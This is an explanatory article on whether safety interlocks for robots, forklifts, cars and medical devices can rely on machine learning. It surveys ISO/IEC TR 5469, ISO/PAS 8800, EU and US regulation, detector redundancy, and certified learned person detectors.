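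Robot makers already have a framework for much of this in the cybersecurity risk assessment that ISO 10218 now requires. The EU's new Machinery Regulation also requires a machine to keep evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not. The obvious threat in both cases is an outsider, but an integrator could also list the robot's own AI among the parties not allowed to alter a safety setting. Neither the standard nor the regulation would have to change much for this, and it would be sensible to start now.

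A useful rule is that the AI may request a stricter limit from the protective function but never a looser one. Some new designs break this rule. NVIDIA gives the example of a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard protection keeps mistaking the trailer's walls for obstacles, so the system mutes it while cameras on the building show that nobody is in the loading area. The muting decision runs on the isolated safety processor, a second program watches for blocked cameras and unfamiliar conditions, and the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. But the system relies on a learned model to find people in the camera images, and if the model misses someone, the forklift's own protection is off while that person is in the loading area.

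## Can the protective function itself use machine learning?

An interlock that limits a car's speed needs a speed sensor and a threshold, but one that keeps the car from hitting pedestrians must first detect them, which today usually takes a neural network trained on labelled images. The protective function is then as hard to review as the learned controller it guards.

Engineers can't fully specify some tasks they might give to machine learning, such as recognizing pedestrians. "Faster than 5 km/h" has an exact meaning, but a description of every pedestrian would have to cover someone kneeling to tie a shoe and a child in a dinosaur costume. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended in 2017 that the standard set different requirements for functions that can't be completely specified, instead of ruling them out. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because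 most safety analysis depends on dividing a system into parts with separate jobs.

The usual checks, such as watchdogs and checksums, don't detect when a classifier misses a pedestrian. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that classifiers often "fail silently", giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Random hardware faults are a smaller worry. TR 5469 cites research showing that deep networks are not very vulnerable to stray bit flips.

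### Detecting something instead of someone

A protective function can sometimes work without recognising people. The Norwegian company Sonair makes an ultrasonic sensor that locates objects in three dimensions. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates it PL d, Category 2. The sensor detects people, body parts and hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone, and the machine can stop without identifying which of these is present. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* presents it as a possible backup for humanoid robots that otherwise rely on cameras and AI.

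The drawback is that a forgotten pallet stops the machine as readily as a person does. A warehouse can avoid this by keeping its aisles clear, but a car in a city passes within a metre or two of parked vans, signposts and people on the pavement. It can't brake for all of them, so it has to identify which ones might move into the road.

### How two detectors miss the same person

A second detector helps less if it misses the same people as the first. Suppose half of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day and half at night. An ordinary camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 100 at night. A thermal camera misses one in 100 by day, because warm surroundings hide a warm body, and one in 1,000 at night. Each camera misses an average of 5,500 pedestrians in a million, and their misses are unrelated to each other within the daytime encounters and within the nighttime ones.

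| Pair of detectors | Pedestrians both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Estimate from multiplying the average miss rates | 30 |
| Two ordinary cameras | 50 |
| One ordinary and one thermal camera | 10 |

The mixed pair does better than the multiplication predicts, because each camera is strong where the other is weak. But both networks learned from examples, and using different sensors doesn't make up for a gap that both training sets share. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 looks unlike anybody in either training set, and each network independently misses half of these people. That adds 250 joint misses per million pedestrians, raising the mixed pair's total from 10 to 260.

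TR 5469 therefore lists other ways to make detectors differ, including separate teams, training data and labelling rules. If a manufacturer relies on redundant networks, TR 5469 suggests showing by simulation that they have no common-cause failures. This evidence is limited, because a simulation can reveal a shared blind spot only for objects included in it. Each detector also needs independent software to process its output. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the woman it hit in time, so a second sensor feeding the same software would probably not have saved her.

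A learned model can also monitor another learned model. One option in TR 5469 is a simpler second network that estimates how much to trust the first one's output. The designer then has to show how independent the two networks are, which is difficult if the second was trained on the first one's outputs.

### What TR 5469 recommends

TR 5469 grades each use of AI on two scales. The *usage level* describes how close the AI is to the protective function:

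| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the protective function, which can act on its decisions automatically | A camera that stops a robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the protective function, with no automatic decisions | A model that looks for signs of wear in a sensor |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A coding agent that writes the stop function |
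| B2 | A development tool for a function that can't | A coding agent that writes a warning display |
| C | Outside the protective function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner that changes how often the interlock has to act |
| D | Outside and isolated, with no effect on it | A model in a secure partition |

The *technology class* describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In Class II they aren't, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods fill it. One product may contain components of several classes. The software libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

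The recommendations depend mostly on the class:

- For Class I, apply the existing standards at every usage level.
- For Class II at levels A1 to C, apply the principles of the existing standards and add requirements for matters such as data, testing and architecture.
- For Class III at levels A1 to C, no adequate set of methods was known when ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024.
- At level D, apply the existing principles whatever the class.

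The AI must also finish learning before it goes into use, except at level D. For example, a camera that stops a robot can't keep adjusting itself in the factory, because its behaviour would drift from the version that engineers tested.

How TR 5469 treats a person detector depends almost entirely on whether the detector is Class II or Class III, but the document has no numerical test for deciding. A manufacturer that believes in its test methods will choose Class II, and a sceptical assessor may disagree. Read literally, the scheme also has an odd result at level B1, where it offers no adequate method for an interlock whose code came from a Class III model, even if the code is ten lines long and engineers can review it like any other.

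ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will succeed TR 5469 and will contain requirements. Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside a protective function, conventional protection around AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC says manufacturers are to use it together with the functional-safety standards that already apply to their product. Part 2 gives guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing the series. Until they finish, a robot maker has no general international standard to cite for a learned protective function.

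### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, covers both AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. It extends ISO 26262 for AI that malfunctions and ISO 21448 for AI that works as designed but isn't good enough. Those two older standards still cover hazard analysis.

Suppose that analysis has produced the requirement that a car must brake for any pedestrian in its path. ISO/PAS 8800 adds four main things:

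- *AI safety requirements* turn this into something testers can measure. Engineers define the conditions the detector must handle, such as rain and street lighting, and limit how often and for how long it may lose sight of a pedestrian.
- *Architectural measures* reduce the harm when the model is wrong. A second kind of sensor and a monitor on the model's output are two possibilities.
- *Data requirements* treat the training and test images as safety-related products. Engineers analyse how a flaw in the data could lead to an accident, for instance if it contains hardly any wheelchair users, then specify, check and maintain the data accordingly.
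- An *assurance argument* connects the evidence to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, much like a safety case. The manufacturer must re-evaluate it periodically using data from cars on the road, and a retrained model needs new validation and approval.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on how often a system may miss pedestrians. The document explains in its introduction that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Two carmakers could therefore both follow it and accept quite different miss rates. It still improves on ISO 26262, which has no requirements for the choice of training data. ISO already lists it for revision.

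### European and American rules

The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Whether this covers a network that stopped learning before the maker sold it is debatable. If it does, every person detector trained by machine learning and fitted to a machine needs the assessment. Otherwise the rule will apply to few products from careful manufacturers, who wouldn't let a protective function learn in service anyway. A maker who gets the assessment to be safe may pay an unnecessary fee, but could have to withdraw the product after wrongly skipping it.

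The EU's AI Act classifies many AI safety components as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. For AI built into regulated products, these duties were due to apply from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them by a year:

| Product | Rule on learned protection | Date |
|---|---|---|
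| Machines, EU | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | 20 January 2027 |
| Machines, EU | Requirements equivalent to the AI Act's, inside the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices, EU | The AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, EU | Future type-approval rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |
| Medical devices, US | Advance authorisation of planned changes | In force |

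Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists AI-enabled medical devices among the products that got the extra year.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance don't qualify on that ground. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that such systems are exempt from the high-risk duties only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A camera that stops a robot when it detects a person is clearly a safety component. A learned planner is harder to classify because it is meant for automation, but its mistakes can kill people.

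Manufacturers have few standards to follow in the meantime. EUROGIP notes that machine builders may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own. But according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management.

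American rules don't single out learned protective functions in the same way. The federal braking standard for cars tests whether the car stops, and a carmaker can meet it with or without machine learning. For medical devices, the main problem has been updates, since a significant change normally needs a new FDA submission. Congress changed this in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their risks and benefits.

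For example, the maker of an insulin-dosing algorithm could get approval to retrain it on data from a new glucose sensor and release each new version without asking again, provided that the version passes tests fixed in advance. Extending the algorithm to young children would probably fall outside the plan. This is a sensible way to handle models that change often, as long as the tests cover the situations in which a new version might be worse.

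### What a certified detector has proved

Some learned detectors are already certified. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera, which stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone, had met SIL 1. The company called it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. German accident insurers have had test principles for systems that distinguish people from objects by shape since 1 February 2026. These principles, DGUV's *GS-BAU-71* (2026), are based partly on the standard for the pedestrian dummies used in car tests.

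A SIL 1 rating doesn't measure how many people the camera misses. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons* takes its performance classes from the existing standards and separately addresses how dependably the sensor detects people in different surroundings. In public places, this may include detecting their wheelchairs, walking sticks or infusion stands.

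Proving a very low miss rate by testing is hardly practical. The stop that protects people from a robot normally needs SIL 2, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If somebody walks into the zone every five minutes, and anyone the camera misses could be hurt, the camera must miss fewer than one person in 12 million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need the camera to detect about 36 million people in a row, and a thousand video frames of the same person count as roughly one person. Even SIL 1 would allow only one miss in 1.2 million. ISO/IEC add that such statistics hold only if the test data resemble the conditions of use.

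*Dependable Person Detection*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that develops these systems, acknowledges that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. Invanta's certificate is an exception, but it is at the lowest integrity level, one level below what most industrial robots need.

### Should the last line of protection be learned?

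Standards bodies used to avoid the question. *AI at work* (2021) noted that an ISO/IEC overview of trustworthy AI from 2020 pointed only to classic protective functions, such as light barriers, for safety-critical tasks. IEC 61508 marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and a developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend trusting the learned parts as little as possible and guarding them with simpler, conventionally engineered ones. But they accept that many guards can't perceive their surroundings without machine learning. For those, they suggest using several different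 detectors and narrowly defined operating conditions, so that each detector has less to get right.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional protection often restricts autonomous machines too much and that AI perception is a promising remedy. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that is meant to outperform light barriers and make the whole installation more efficient.

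Cars provide better evidence that learned protection prevents accidents. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2022 that automatic braking with pedestrian detection, which commonly relies on trained image recognition, was associated with about 27 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. She found no difference on unlit roads at night. A speed limiter or a bumper switch could hardly have prevented those crashes without making the car useless, so the realistic alternative was no protection.

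A high integrity level can be misleading here, as some illustrative figures show. In 1,000 dangerous encounters between forklifts and people, a laser scanner at ankle height covers 600 and fails in one of every 500 of those. The encounters it doesn't cover include somebody leaning into the truck's path from a raised platform. A camera that uses machine learning covers 950 encounters, including all of the scanner's, but misses the person in one of every 50 of those.

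| Protection | Accidents remaining |
|---|---|
| Scanner only | 401 |
| Camera only | 69 |
| Both, and either can stop the truck | 57 |

The scanner would qualify for SIL 2 and the camera only for SIL 1 based on failure probability alone, yet the camera prevents far more accidents. An integrity level measures only how reliably a function handles the hazards in its specification, so covering more hazards does not raise it.

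Whether a camera does better than the scanner depends on their miss rates, and a camera with a dirty lens could easily do worse. Using both is safer than using the scanner alone, whatever the camera's miss rate, provided the camera can trigger extra stops but can't block the scanner's. TR 5469 puts this kind of AI at level C because the risk would be acceptable even if the AI failed. The main drawback is more spurious trips, which could tempt workers to disable the system.

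Much of the commercial interest is in the opposite arrangement, in which the camera lets a factory remove a fence or run a robot faster near people. The camera is then at level A1, and anyone it misses no longer has the protection that the fence or the lower speed provided. Removing a fence therefore requires much stronger evidence than adding a camera and keeping the fence.
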